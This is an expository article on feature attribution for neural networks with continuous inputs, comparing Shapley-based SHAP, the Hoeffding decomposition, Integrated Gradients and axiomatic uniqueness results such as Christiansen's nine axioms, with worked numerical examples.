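# Shapley attribution and the Hoeffding decomposition for neural networks with continuous inputs

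## Background: Shapley values, SHAP and the Hoeffding decomposition

Feature attribution divides a model's output at one input among that input's features. A neural network with continuous inputs takes a vector $x$ of $d$ real numbers, such as a patient's age, blood pressure and body mass index, and returns one number $f(x)$, such as a forecast of how far a disease will progress. Someone who must act on the forecast will want to know how much each feature contributed to it. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, split the user's question into which features mattered and by how much.

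Some models' outputs are easy to divide among their features. For example, $f(x) = 3x_1 + 2x_2$ is a sum of two terms, one per feature. But if $f(x) = x_1 x_2$ and the inputs are 2 and 3, the output is 6, and no particular part of the 6 belongs to either input. To divide it we have to choose a rule, and we have to justify that rule. A trained network combines its inputs in this non-additive way throughout.

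The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory. Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a way to divide the proceeds of a joint venture among its members, and the explanation method SHAP applies it to models, giving each feature one number. The Hoeffding decomposition comes from statistics and goes back to Wassily Hoeffding in 1948. It splits the whole function $f$ into functions of single features and functions of groups of features. The people who use these two methods have tended to work on different problems. Herren, Hahn and Alcantara (2022) point out in *Statistical Aspects of SHAP* that machine learning explainability deals with models that are fast to run but may have hundreds of features, while sensitivity analysis, where the Hoeffding decomposition is commonly used, deals with slow simulations from physics and engineering that have comparatively few inputs.

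### The Shapley value

A cooperative game consists of a set of players $N = \{1, \dots, d\}$ and a function $v$ that assigns a number $v(S)$ to every subset $S$ of the players. Game theorists call the subset a coalition and the number its worth: what the members of $S$ could obtain by working together without the rest. By convention $v(\varnothing) = 0$. The problem is to divide $v(N)$, the worth of everyone together, among the individual players. Shapley's answer gives player $i$ the amount

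$$\phi_i(v) = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d - |S| - 1)!}{d!}\,\bigl(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr).$$

The difference in the large brackets is the marginal contribution of $i$ to the coalition $S$, the amount by which the worth changes when $i$ joins. Hart, in *Classical Cooperative Theory II*, describes the players entering a room one at a time in random order. The fraction in front is the probability that exactly the players in $S$ are already inside when $i$ enters. So the Shapley value is a player's average marginal contribution over all $d!$ orders of arrival. With three players, the weights are 1/3 for arriving first, 1/3 for arriving last, and 1/6 for each of the two ways of arriving second.

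Other averages are possible, and the case for this one rests on four axioms:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to the whole, $\sum_i \phi_i(v) = v(N)$.
- Symmetry: players who make the same difference to every coalition get the same share. If $v(S \cup \{i\}) = v(S \cup \{j\})$ for every $S$ that contains neither $i$ nor $j$, then $\phi_i(v) = \phi_j(v)$.
- Dummy: a player who never makes a difference gets nothing. If $v(S \cup \{i\}) = v(S)$ for every $S$, then $\phi_i(v) = 0$.
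- Linearity: the shares in a weighted sum of two games are the weighted sums of the shares, $\phi_i(av + bw) = a\,\phi_i(v) + b\,\phi_i(w)$.

Shapley proved that his formula is the only rule that satisfies all four. (Accounts differ in how they count. Sobolev, in *Shapley value*, lists three axioms, because his version of efficiency already denies dummy players a share, and many authors ask only for additivity, the case $a = b = 1$, since the other axioms supply the rest.)

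Hart's sketch of the proof starts with a group of players $T$ and the game in which a coalition has worth 1 if it contains all of $T$ and 0 otherwise. By the dummy axiom, players outside $T$ get 0. By efficiency and symmetry, the members of $T$ get $1/|T|$ each. Every game is a weighted sum of games of this kind, so linearity determines the shares in every game.

The theorem concerns how the shares are derived from $v$, and leaves open where $v$ comes from. This is harmless in a game whose worths are sums of money, but much less so when someone has to construct the game from a neural network.

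### How SHAP turns a model into a game

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, short for SHapley Additive exPlanations. It treats an explanation as a small model, made up of a constant plus one number for each feature that is present. Only the Shapley formula meets three conditions on this model: its terms add up to the original model's output at the input being explained; an absent feature gets zero; and if the original model changes so that a feature's marginal contribution rises or stays the same in every coalition, the feature's attribution does not fall. The proof draws on a 1985 theorem by H. Peyton Young, which replaces the dummy and linearity axioms with a condition on marginal contributions.

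To apply the formula to a model at an input $x$, we treat the features as the players and let $v(S)$ be the model's output when only the features in $S$ are known. An ordinary network needs all $d$ inputs to produce an output, so computing $v(S)$ requires a rule for removing the other features. Such a rule is called a removal operator, and the resulting $v$ is the value function. Three removal operators are in common use. Below, $x_S$ denotes the values of the features in $S$, and $\bar S$ denotes the features outside $S$.

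The simplest fixes the absent features at a reference input $b$, the baseline, which might be all zeros or the average of the data:

$$v_{\text{base}}(S) = f(x_S, b_{\bar S}).$$

With three features, $v_{\text{base}}(\{1\}) = f(x_1, b_2, b_3)$, and the other seven subsets follow the same rule. The points $x$ and $b$ are opposite corners of a box. The calculation uses the network's outputs only at the box's $2^d$ corners, so its outputs inside the box don't affect the attributions.

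The second value function averages over the absent features, drawing them from their own distribution and ignoring the values of the known ones:

$$v_{\text{int}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\bigr].$$

Shapley attribution with this value function is interventional SHAP, or marginal SHAP. The third also averages, but draws the absent features from their distribution given the known ones:

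$$v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\bigr].$$

This gives conditional SHAP, also called observational SHAP. For example, a model might take height and weight, with only the height known to be two metres. The interventional version fills in weights from the whole population, while the conditional version fills in weights typical of people who are two metres tall.

Lundberg and Lee's paper contains all three. They define SHAP values by the conditional expectation. Since that is hard to compute, they offer two optional simplifications. The first assumes independent features, which turns the conditional average into the interventional one. The second also assumes a linear model, which allows a single baseline at the mean. Software and later papers adopted different versions under the same name. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2020)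 separated the versions again and observed that they can give very different results, so the uniqueness theorem determines the formula but still allows more than one explanation.

When the features are independent, $x_S$ carries no information about the absent features, so their conditional distribution equals their marginal distribution, and $v_{\text{cond}}$ and $v_{\text{int}}$ are equal for every model. They can differ when features are dependent. If the baseline $b$ is drawn from the data distribution, the average of $v_{\text{base}}(S)$ is $v_{\text{int}}(S)$ by definition. Because the Shapley formula is linear in $v$, averaging the attributions computed for each baseline gives the same result as computing them from $v_{\text{int}}$. Herren and colleagues show the same for the regression form that SHAP software usually uses.

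A single baseline generally can't replace an average over baselines, even if it is the mean input. Take the one-feature model $f(x) = x^2$ with $x$ uniform between −1 and 1, and explain the output at $x = 0.5$. Against the mean input, 0, the feature gets $0.25 - 0 = 0.25$. Against the average over baselines, it gets $0.25 - 1/3$, or about −0.08. Both values are correct, and their signs differ because the output is higher than the output at the mean input but lower than the mean output. According to *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, 2025), using the mean input as the only baseline is exact if the features are independent and the model is multilinear, meaning linear in each feature when the others stay fixed. Products of different features are multilinear, but squares are not, and neural networks generally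 aren't either.

In each version, $v(\varnothing)$ is usually not zero, so efficiency takes the form $\sum_i \phi_i = f(x) - v(\varnothing)$. The attributions add up to the difference between the output at $x$ and a starting value, which is $f(b)$ for a single baseline and the mean output $\mathbb{E}[f(X)]$ for the other two versions.

Computing Shapley values exactly requires $v(S)$ for all $2^d$ coalitions, and there are 8 coalitions for three features and over a billion for thirty. Practical methods sample the orders in which features arrive or, as in Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP, fit a weighted linear regression to a sample of coalitions.

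### The Hoeffding decomposition

Hoeffding's approach starts from a function and the distribution of its inputs, rather than from a particular input. Later writers trace this general way of splitting functions of independent variables to his 1948 paper, *A Class of Statistics with Asymptotically Normal Distribution*. Hoeffding's own aim there was to study averages of a function over all selections of a few observations from a sample, and when such averages approach a normal distribution. The decomposition is also called functional ANOVA (analysis of variance) or HDMR (high-dimensional model representation).

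Suppose the features $X_1, \dots, X_d$ are independent and $f(X)$ has finite variance. The decomposition writes

$$f(x) = \sum_{S \subseteq N} f_S(x_S),$$

with one component $f_S$ for each set of features. A component for a single feature is a main effect, a component for two or more is an interaction, and $f_\varnothing$ is a constant. The formula, which Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Functional ANOVA*, state for the independent case, is an alternating sum of conditional expectations:

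$$f_S(x_S) = \sum_{T \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S| - |T|}\, \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X) \mid X_T = x_T\bigr].$$

The small cases show what the signs do. The constant $f_\varnothing$ is the mean output. The main effect $f_1(x_1)$ is $\mathbb{E}[f \mid x_1] - \mathbb{E}[f]$, the amount by which knowledge of $x_1$ shifts the expected output. The interaction of features 1 and 2 is

$$f_{12}(x_1, x_2) = \mathbb{E}[f \mid x_1, x_2] - \mathbb{E}[f \mid x_1] - \mathbb{E}[f \mid x_2] + \mathbb{E}[f],$$

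where the last term goes back in because the two before it each subtracted the mean once. What remains is the part of the expected output that needs both values and that no sum of separate effects can supply. Owen and Prieur (2016), in *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs*, write the same thing as a recursion: take the expected output given $x_S$, and subtract every component that belongs to a smaller set inside $S$. Read the other way round, the expected output given $x_S$ is the sum of all components whose features lie within $S$.

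Every component $f_S$ except the constant is centred, meaning that it averages to zero over any one of its own features with the others held fixed. To show this for a feature $i$ in $S$, we pair each subset $T$ that contains $i$ with $T \setminus \{i\}$. The two terms have opposite signs in the alternating sum. Because the features are independent, averaging over $X_i$ turns the term for $T$ into the term for $T \setminus \{i\}$, so every pair cancels.

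The components are also mutually orthogonal, which means that $\mathbb{E}[f_S(X_S)\, f_T(X_T)] = 0$ whenever $S$ and $T$ are different sets. This follows from centring. Some feature belongs to only one of the two sets, and averaging the product over that feature first gives zero, because one component is constant in it and the other averages to zero.

Orthogonality makes the variances add up, $\operatorname{Var} f(X) = \sum_S \operatorname{Var} f_S(X_S)$, so each component accounts for part of the model's variance. Sobol' indices, the standard measures of global sensitivity analysis, are sums of these parts. *Fourier Analysis on the Boolean Hypercube via Hoeffding Functional Decomposition* (2025) notes that independence also guarantees that the decomposition exists and is unique. Uniqueness depends on the centring condition, because without it one could move part of an interaction into a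 main effect without changing the sum.

### An example by hand

Let $f(x) = x_1 + x_2 x_3$, with the three features independent and uniform between −1 and 1. Each feature has mean zero, so an unknown $x_1$ contributes 0 on average, and the product $x_2 x_3$ contributes 0 on average unless both $x_2$ and $x_3$ are known. For each set of known features, the table gives the expected output, its value at the input $(0.5, 1, -1)$, and the component that results from the alternating sum.

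| Known features $S$ | Expected output given $x_S$ | At $(0.5, 1, -1)$ | Component $f_S$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | $x_1$ | 0.5 | $x_1$ |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 2 | $x_1$ | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1, 3 | $x_1$ | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2, 3 | $x_2 x_3$ | −1 | $x_2 x_3$ |
| 1, 2, 3 | $x_1 + x_2 x_3$ | −0.5 | 0 |

The only nonzero components are the main effect $x_1$ and the interaction $x_2 x_3$, which are the two terms of the original formula. Both components average to zero, and so does their product $x_1 x_2 x_3$, as orthogonality requires. The variance of $x_1$ is 1/3 and that of $x_2 x_3$ is 1/9, so the main effect accounts for three quarters of the output variance and the interaction for one quarter.

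The third column is the SHAP game at $(0.5, 1, -1)$. Feature 1 raises the value by 0.5 whichever coalition it joins, so $\phi_1 = 0.5$. For feature 2 the formula gives

$$\phi_2 = \tfrac13(0 - 0) + \tfrac16(0.5 - 0.5) + \tfrac16(-1 - 0) + \tfrac13(-0.5 - 0.5) = -0.5,$$

where the coalitions it joins are, in order, the empty one, feature 1, feature 3, and features 1 and 3 together. Feature 3 gets −0.5 by the same sum. In terms of the room, whichever of features 2 and 3 enters second brings the whole product with it, a change of −1, and each of them enters second in half the orders. The three attributions, 0.5, −0.5 and −0.5, add up to −0.5, which is the output at this input minus the mean output of zero.

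### Three questions

The Shapley and Hoeffding constructions differ in several respects that can vary separately, so comparing them does not reduce to a single choice between the two.

Both Shapley attributions and decompositions depend on how features are removed. The calculation above averaged over the missing inputs. Replacing them with a baseline at the origin would have given the same attributions, since this model is multilinear and the origin is the mean. A baseline at $(1, 1, 1)$ instead gives −0.5, 0 and −2. Feature 2's attribution is 0 because its value at the input equals its baseline value, and the sum is −2.5 because the starting value is now $f(1,1,1) = 2$. If removed features are fixed at a baseline, the same alternating sum yields what *Counterfactual explainability and analysis of variance* (2024) calls the anchored decomposition. For the baseline $(1, 1, 1)$, its components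 are the constant 2, the main effects $x_1 - 1$, $x_2 - 1$ and $x_3 - 1$, and the interaction $(x_2 - 1)(x_3 - 1)$. These also sum to $x_1 + x_2 x_3$, but features 2 and 3 now have main effects, which they lacked under averaging. Sarpong and Commey regard the value function as often the most consequential choice in Shapley-based attribution.

Explanations also differ in whether they report interactions separately or divide them among the features. At $(0.5, 1, -1)$ the Hoeffding components are 0.5 for feature 1 and −1 for features 2 and 3 jointly. Shapley attribution splits the −1 equally between features 2 and 3, so one can't tell from the attributions alone that there was an interaction. The model $g(x) = x_1 - \tfrac12 x_2 + \tfrac12 x_3$ has no interactions but receives the same three attributions at this input. Reversing the signs of $x_2$ and $x_3$ together leaves $f$ at −0.5 but raises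 $g$ to 1.5. Fumagalli and colleagues classify explanation methods by how much the feature distribution influences them and, separately, by how much interactions do.

Pointwise Shapley attribution defines a new game at each input $x$ and returns $d$ numbers there, whereas a Hoeffding component is a function over all inputs. But one can also evaluate a component at a single input, as the last paragraph did, or let $x$ vary in a Shapley attribution. In the example, letting $x$ vary gives the functions $\phi_1(x) = x_1$ and $\phi_2(x) = \phi_3(x) = \tfrac12 x_2 x_3$. The attribution to feature 2 depends on feature 3 as well, so it cannot be plotted as a single curve against $x_2$. A Hoeffding component $f_S$, by contrast, depends only on the features in $S$.

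## Pointwise Shapley attribution defended by axioms about whole functions

Shapley's axioms are about games in which each player is either in or out. Baseline Shapley attribution therefore reduces a continuous model to its outputs at the corners of a box, which *Explaining black box decisions by Shapley cohort refinement* (2019) describes as "just $2^d$ numbers". Christiansen (2023), in *Axiomatic characterization of pointwise Shapley decompositions*, objects that this ignores the function's structure everywhere else, and that Shapley's axioms therefore justify the method only to a limited extent. Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and Charpentier (2025), in *Beyond Shapley Values*, call the relevance of such axioms to feature attribution debatable in general.

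Two models can agree at every corner of the box and still differ greatly inside it. Take $f(x) = x_1 + x_2$ and $g(x) = x_1 + x_2 + \sin(\pi x_1)\sin(\pi x_2)$, with the input $(1, 1)$ and the baseline at the origin. The sine term vanishes at all four corners, so both models output 0, 1, 1 and 2, and each feature gets 1 under either model. At $(0.5, 0.5)$, however, $f$ is 1 and $g$ is 2. A user who also asks for attributions at $(0.5, 0.5)$ will see the difference, because the new box has different corners. But Shapley's theorem applies to one box at a time and assumes that two models with the same corner values must get the same attributions. Someone who cares about the whole function would want an argument for that assumption.

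One way to look for an argument is to state axioms about $f$ as a whole function, called functional axioms, and see which formulas satisfy them. Christiansen did this and arrived back at the pointwise formula. Economists who study how to share joint costs had asked much the same question decades earlier, and their answer depends on which extra axioms one accepts.

### The four axioms leave infinitely many methods

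Sundararajan and Najmi restate Shapley's four axioms for a model $f$, an input $x$ and a baseline $b$. Efficiency and linearity keep the same form. A dummy feature is now one that does not affect the output of $f$ at any input. Symmetry requires two features to get equal attributions if swapping them never changes the output of $f$ and if they have equal values in $x$ and equal values in $b$.

Symmetry is a weaker requirement when it is stated for whole functions. An example is $f(x) = x_1^2 x_2$ at $(1, 1)$ with baseline zero. In the game at this input, either feature alone is worth 0 and both together are worth 1, so the players are interchangeable and Shapley's original axioms give each of them 1/2. But $f$ itself is not symmetric, because swapping the features turns it into $x_1 x_2^2$. The functional symmetry axiom therefore doesn't apply, and other ways to divide the 1 are possible.

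A large family of them comes from moving gradually from the baseline to the input. We choose a path $\gamma(t)$ with $\gamma(0) = b$ and $\gamma(1) = x$, along which no feature ever reverses direction, and credit each feature with the change in output that its own movement causes:

$$A_i^{\gamma}(x) = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\bigl(\gamma(t)\bigr)\,\gamma_i'(t)\,dt.$$

By the chain rule, the terms under the integral add up over the features to the rate at which $f$ changes along the path, so the attributions add up to $f(x) - f(b)$. A dummy feature has a derivative of zero everywhere, so its attribution is zero. Differentiation and integration are linear, so the attributions are linear in $f$. Attribution along any path therefore satisfies three of the four axioms, and so does any average over paths. Baseline Shapley attribution is such an average, taken over $d!$ paths along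 the edges of the box, one for each ordering of the features.

Using only one arrival order breaks symmetry. Sundararajan and Najmi use this method to correct Lundberg and Lee's claim that their three conditions on SHAP make symmetry redundant. The fixed order 1, 2, 3 gives feature 3 the whole output of $x_1 x_2 x_3$ and still meets all three conditions, so Lundberg and Lee's uniqueness theorem needs symmetry as an additional assumption.

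*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) adds a mild condition to efficiency, linearity and dummy. If moving any feature from baseline to input never lowers the output, then no attribution can be negative. For functions with convergent power series, the methods that satisfy all four conditions are exactly the averages of path methods, but the conditions don't determine which paths to average over.

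### Integrated Gradients

The most direct path is the straight line from $b$ to $x$. It gives Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017):

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - b_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\bigl(b + t(x - b)\bigr)\,dt.$$

The formula takes the average slope of the output in feature $i$ along the line and multiplies it by the distance the feature has moved. Economists call it Aumann–Shapley cost sharing, after a 1974 book in which Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley extended the Shapley value to games with infinitely many players, each of negligible size.

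For $x_1^2 x_2$ at $(1, 1)$, the partial derivatives are $2x_1x_2$ and $x_1^2$. On the line from the origin they equal $2t^2$ and $t^2$, and integrating them from 0 to 1 gives attributions of 2/3 and 1/3. Baseline Shapley gives 1/2 and 1/2. Both methods satisfy all four functional axioms, and so does any weighted average of the two. Infinitely many methods therefore satisfy the axioms, and they can attribute any amount from 1/2 to 2/3 to $x_1$, with the rest going to $x_2$.

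Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients can both be seen as extensions of Shapley's value to continuous inputs, and Sundararajan and Najmi sketch a limit argument that connects them. They split each feature's movement from baseline to input into $m$ equal steps, treat every step as a separate player, compute ordinary Shapley values for the $dm$ players, and add up each feature's values. With $m = 1$ this is baseline Shapley. Each order of the players corresponds to a walk through a grid from baseline to input. As $m$ grows, the grid becomes finer and nearly all random walks of this kind stay close to the diagonal, so the totals approach Integrated Gradients if $f$ is smooth.

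For $x_1^2 x_2$ at $(1, 1)$, we can calculate the totals and their limit exactly. If $k$ of feature 1's $m$ steps come before a given step of feature 2, that step adds $(k/m)^2/m$. The number $k$ is equally likely to be any of $0, 1, \dots, m$, so the average of $(k/m)^2$ is $(2m+1)/(6m)$. Feature 2 has $m$ steps, so this average is also its total. It is 1/2 for $m = 1$, 5/12 for $m = 2$ and 0.35 for $m = 10$, and it tends to 1/3 as $m$ grows.

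A related limit appears in models whose input is a function. *OperatorSHAP* (Stiller, Czaja and colleagues, 2026) studies networks that take a whole field, such as the air velocity at every point of a region, and predict another field. The players are the points of a spatial grid, so a finer grid has more of them. In a one-dimensional fluid-flow problem, the Shapley values, rescaled for the number of players, were closer to the Aumann–Shapley density on a grid of 128 points than on one of 32.

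Integrated Gradients requires a gradient along the path from the baseline to the input. If a model outputs 1 when $x_1 > 0.5$ and 0 otherwise, its slope is zero except at the jump, so the integral omits the jump and the attributions sum to 0 even when the output changes by 1. Stiller and colleagues note this failure for thresholded predictions. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give a subtler example, $\max(x_1, x_2)$ at $(1, 1)$ with baseline zero. The two features are equal along the whole path, and the partial derivatives don't exist where they are equal. Baseline Shapley works for both models because it only compares outputs.

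### How the two methods differ

The table gives the attributions to features 1 and 2 for three functions, always with baseline zero.

| Function | Input | Baseline Shapley | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(x_1 + x_2)^3$ | $(5, 1)$ | 170 and 46 | 180 and 36 |
| $x_1^2 x_2$ | $(1, 1)$ | 1/2 and 1/2 | 2/3 and 1/3 |
| $\min(x_1, x_2)$ | $(5, 1)$ | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 and 1 |

In the cube, feature 1 alone produces $5^3 = 125$, feature 2 alone produces 1, and together they produce $6^3 = 216$. Feature 1 adds 125 if it is included first and 215 if it is included last, so its Shapley value is the average, 170. Under Integrated Gradients, the slope with respect to either feature is $3(6t)^2$ along the line, which averages 36. The features therefore get $5 \times 36 = 180$ and $1 \times 36 = 36$, the same 5 to 1 ratio as the inputs.

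The difference of 10 comes from the mixed terms of the expanded cube. At $(5, 1)$, the terms $x_1^3$, $3x_1^2x_2$, $3x_1x_2^2$ and $x_2^3$ equal 125, 75, 15 and 1. Both methods attribute the 125 to $x_1$ and the 1 to $x_2$. Baseline Shapley splits each mixed term equally between the two features, while Integrated Gradients splits the 75 between $x_1$ and $x_2$ in the ratio 2 to 1 and the 15 in the ratio 1 to 2. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn state the general rule for a product of powers with baseline zero. Shapley attribution gives equal shares to all features in the product, and Integrated Gradients gives shares in proportion to the exponents. Their example is $x_1^{100} x_2$ at $(2, 2)$, where the output is $2^{101}$. They consider an equal split naive and a split of 100 to 1 equitable.

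Sundararajan and Najmi print the baseline Shapley attributions for the minimum function at $(5, 1)$ as 2.5 and −1.5, but both should be 0.5. With baseline zero, $\min(5, 0)$ and $\min(0, 1)$ are both 0, so neither feature alone changes the output, and each gets half of $\min(5, 1) = 1$. The printed numbers would be right if an absent feature were dropped from the minimum instead of set to zero, because feature 1 alone would then give 5. Integrated Gradients attributes the whole output to feature 2, because $x_2$ is the smaller value all along the line from the origin to $(5, 1)$.

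The methods also evaluate the network on different inputs. For an image with an all-black baseline, Integrated Gradients uses the same picture at different brightnesses. Baseline Shapley uses pictures in which some pixels are black and the others keep their original values. Sundararajan and Najmi think these mixed pictures are more likely to be unrealistic.

Sun and Sundararajan (2011), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions*, prove that the two methods agree for all inputs and baselines exactly when the function is a multilinear function plus a sum of functions of single features. This class includes the running example $x_1 + x_2x_3$ and also $x_1^2 + x_2x_3$, but not the three functions in the table. Within the class, a few natural axioms uniquely determine the shared method, without any of the more contentious axioms. Trained networks generally fall outside the class.

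### Extra axioms that select one method

Outside that class, further axioms have to decide. Friedman and Moulin (1995), in *Three Methods to Share Joint Costs or Surplus*, which appeared in a journal in 1999, worked this out for cost sharing. In their setting several people demand different amounts of different goods, a function gives the total cost of meeting all demands, and each person has to pay a share. Cost plays the part of the model's output and demands play the part of the features. Three of their axioms matter here, in the form that Sundararajan and Najmi give them for models:

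- Affine scale invariance: a change in the unit or the zero point of a feature, made consistently in the model, the input and the baseline, leaves the attributions alone. A temperature feature gets the same attribution in Celsius and in Fahrenheit.
- Demand monotonicity: if the output never falls when feature $i$ rises, then the attribution to $i$ doesn't fall when the value of $i$ at the input rises and everything else stays fixed.
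- Proportionality: if the baseline is zero and the output depends only on the sum of the features, the attributions are proportional to the features' values.

Sundararajan and Najmi derive two uniqueness results from the theorems about cost sharing, both under some technical conditions. Baseline Shapley is the only method that satisfies the four functional axioms, affine scale invariance and demand monotonicity. If proportionality replaces demand monotonicity, Integrated Gradients is the only method that satisfies the axioms.

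Friedman and Moulin show that demand monotonicity and proportionality are incompatible for methods that satisfy additivity and dummy. In the examples above, baseline Shapley violates proportionality and Integrated Gradients violates demand monotonicity. The cube depends only on $x_1 + x_2$, so proportionality requires attributions in the ratio 5 to 1, but baseline Shapley gives 170 and 46. For $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with $x_2 = 1$, Integrated Gradients gives feature 1 the whole output, 0.9, at $x_1 = 0.9$ but nothing at $x_1 = 5$, although raising $x_1$ never lowers the minimum.

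In cost sharing, costs never fall when demand rises, demands are non-negative, and the natural baseline is zero, but none of this holds for a network. Sundararajan and Najmi therefore use affine scale invariance to move the baseline to zero and to flip the sign of any feature below it. They then write the model as a difference of two functions that never decrease. For example, $x_1 - x_2^2$ on the unit square falls with slope at most 2, so adding $2x_1 + 2x_2$ yields a function that never decreases. The original model is this function minus $2x_1 + 2x_2$, and linearity gives its attributions as the difference between two sets of cost shares.

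Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022), object to applying cost-sharing theorems to networks in this way. The theorems assume cost functions that never decrease and have continuous derivatives, and they allow only non-negative shares. Networks with ReLU units, which compute $\max(0, z)$ and have a kink at zero, satisfy neither assumption about the function. The criticism applies to Sundararajan and Najmi's proof and to the original 2017 uniqueness claim for Integrated Gradients, to which others also found counterexamples. Sun and Sundararajan had been more careful in 2011. They suspected that the theorems would carry over after some modification, but left the question open.

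Lundstrom and Razaviyayn have since repaired the result for Integrated Gradients in a 2025 paper in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. For networks built from smooth layers and ReLU units, wherever the integral exists, Integrated Gradients is the only method that satisfies linearity, efficiency, affine scale invariance, proportionality and the condition on negative attributions described above. They concede that proportionality looks more sensible for money than for the features of a model. Dividing a fund's returns in proportion to the dollars each person invested seems fair, but a patient's age and blood pressure are not amounts of the same thing.

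### Christiansen's nine axioms

Christiansen approaches the problem without cost sharing and without a restriction to smooth models. He starts from a function $f$ of $d$ real features and asks for $d$ functions $G_1, \dots, G_d$, where $G_i(x)$ is the contribution of feature $i$ at the input $x$. A decomposition rule assigns such functions to every $f$, and he imposes nine axioms on the rule:

- A1: The contributions add up to the model, $f = G_1 + \dots + G_d$, at every input.
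- A2: Renumbering the features renumbers the contributions and has no other effect.
- A3: If $f$ doesn't depend on feature $i$, then $G_i$ is constant.
- A4: The contributions for a sum of two models are the sums of the contributions for each.
- A5: Multiplying a model by a nonzero number multiplies its contributions by the same number.
- A6: If $f$ doesn't depend on feature $i$, then none of the contributions depends on it.
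- A7: If a sequence of models converges to $f$ at every input, their contributions converge to the contributions for $f$ at every input.
- A8: If $f$ is continuous, so are its contributions.
- A9: If one expresses each feature on a new scale, through a continuous and invertible map that keeps zero at zero, the contributions stay the same apart from being functions of the new values.

The first five axioms closely resemble Shapley's. A3 requires only a constant contribution, where Shapley's dummy axiom requires zero, because A1 makes the contributions add up to the full output rather than to its difference from a starting value. A constant model's output must therefore be assigned to the features, even though none of them affects it. A6, A8 and A9 have no counterpart in a single game because they link the contributions at one input to those at others.

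Christiansen proves that only one rule can satisfy all nine axioms on the Borel measurable functions. These include all continuous functions, all ordinary step functions, and whatever one can reach from them by taking pointwise limits again and again, so they cover any network in use. The rule is

$$G_i(x) = \frac{f(0)}{d} + \phi_i(x),$$

where $\phi_i(x)$ is the baseline Shapley attribution with the baseline at zero. The first term is an equal share of the starting value $f(0)$, which SHAP would report separately. Axioms that Christiansen designed to respect the whole function thus select the very formula that appears to ignore most of it.

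### From constants to all measurable functions

The proof covers progressively larger classes of functions. For a constant function, A6 implies that every contribution is constant, A2 that they are all equal, and A1 that each is $1/d$ of the total.

For a product of two features, $f(x) = x_1x_2$, doubling the scale of feature 1 doubles $f$, so by A9 and A5 it doubles both contributions. The same holds for any other scaling factor and for feature 2, so $G_i(\beta_1 x_1, \beta_2 x_2) = \beta_1\beta_2\, G_i(x_1, x_2)$. All contributions away from the axes therefore follow from those at $(1, 1)$, where A1 and A2 give each feature 1/2. If we let a scaling factor shrink to zero, A8 shows that the contributions vanish on the axes. Therefore $G_1 = G_2 = \tfrac12 x_1x_2$.

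Powers are just products on another scale. For positive values, the change of scale from $x_1$ to $x_1^2$ turns $x_1x_2$ into $x_1^2x_2$, and by A9 the equal division survives. Squaring is not invertible on the whole line, so Christiansen treats the positive and negative parts of each feature separately and joins the pieces with A4 and A5. (The printed proof also uses negative scale factors here, for which the scaling identity fails when $f$ contains only the positive part of a feature. The gap is easy to close. A map that doubles negative values and leaves positive ones alone doesn't change such an $f$, so by A9 the contributions at a negative value and at its double are equal. But scaling says that the second are twice the first, so both are zero, as the formula requires.)

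A4 and A5 extend the formula from products of powers to all polynomials. Any continuous function is a pointwise limit of polynomials that approximate it more and more closely on larger and larger boxes, so A7 extends the formula to continuous functions. Applying A7 to further pointwise limits extends it to all Borel functions.

Christiansen's first application is a stock in a foreign currency, with initial price $s_0$ and exchange rate $c_0$. If the price changes by $x_1$ and the rate by $x_2$, the owner gains $(s_0 + x_1)(c_0 + x_2) - s_0c_0$ in the home currency. The formula attributes $x_1c_0 + \tfrac12x_1x_2$ to the price and $x_2s_0 + \tfrac12x_1x_2$ to the exchange rate. For example, if the price rises from 100 to 110 and the rate from 0.9 to 1.0, the owner gains 20, of which 9.5 comes from the price and 10.5 from the rate. This is a good illustration but a weak test, because the gain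 is multilinear and Integrated Gradients gives the same division.

His second application does separate the methods. The members of a household have individual electricity meters but share one contract, and the bill depends on their total consumption. If the bill is $20 + 10\sqrt{x_1 + x_2}$ and the readings are 9 and 16, the household owes 70. The formula divides the fixed charge of 20 equally. The first person's consumption would add 30 to the bill if counted first and 10 if counted second, so the formula assigns that person the average, 20, and assigns the remaining 30 to the second person. Their totals are 30 and 40. Dividing the variable charge of 50 in proportion to consumption would give 18 and 32, for totals of 28 and 42. Many households would probably prefer the proportional bill, so we should ask which of the nine axioms rules it out.

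### What the rescaling axiom does

A9 rules out all the step-by-step methods from the limit argument except $m = 1$. Without A9, each number of steps $m$ gives a different admissible rule. Adding an equal share of $f(0)$ to each feature's total makes the method satisfy A1 to A8, since it is a finite sum of model outputs, treats the features alike, and gives a feature with no effect only its share of $f(0)$. For $m = 2$, the rule evaluates the model halfway between zero and the input, and at $(1, 1)$ it gives feature 2 a share of 5/12 in $x_1^2x_2$ but 1/2 in $x_1x_2$. A9 requires these shares to be equal.

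A change of scale can keep 0 and $x_i$ fixed while moving the old halfway point almost anywhere between them. A rule that evaluates the model at the halfway point will therefore generally give a different answer on the new scale. Only the corners of the box stay fixed under every such change. The pointwise formula ignores the model's values between the corners because accepting A9 and the other axioms means accepting that those values shouldn't count at this input.

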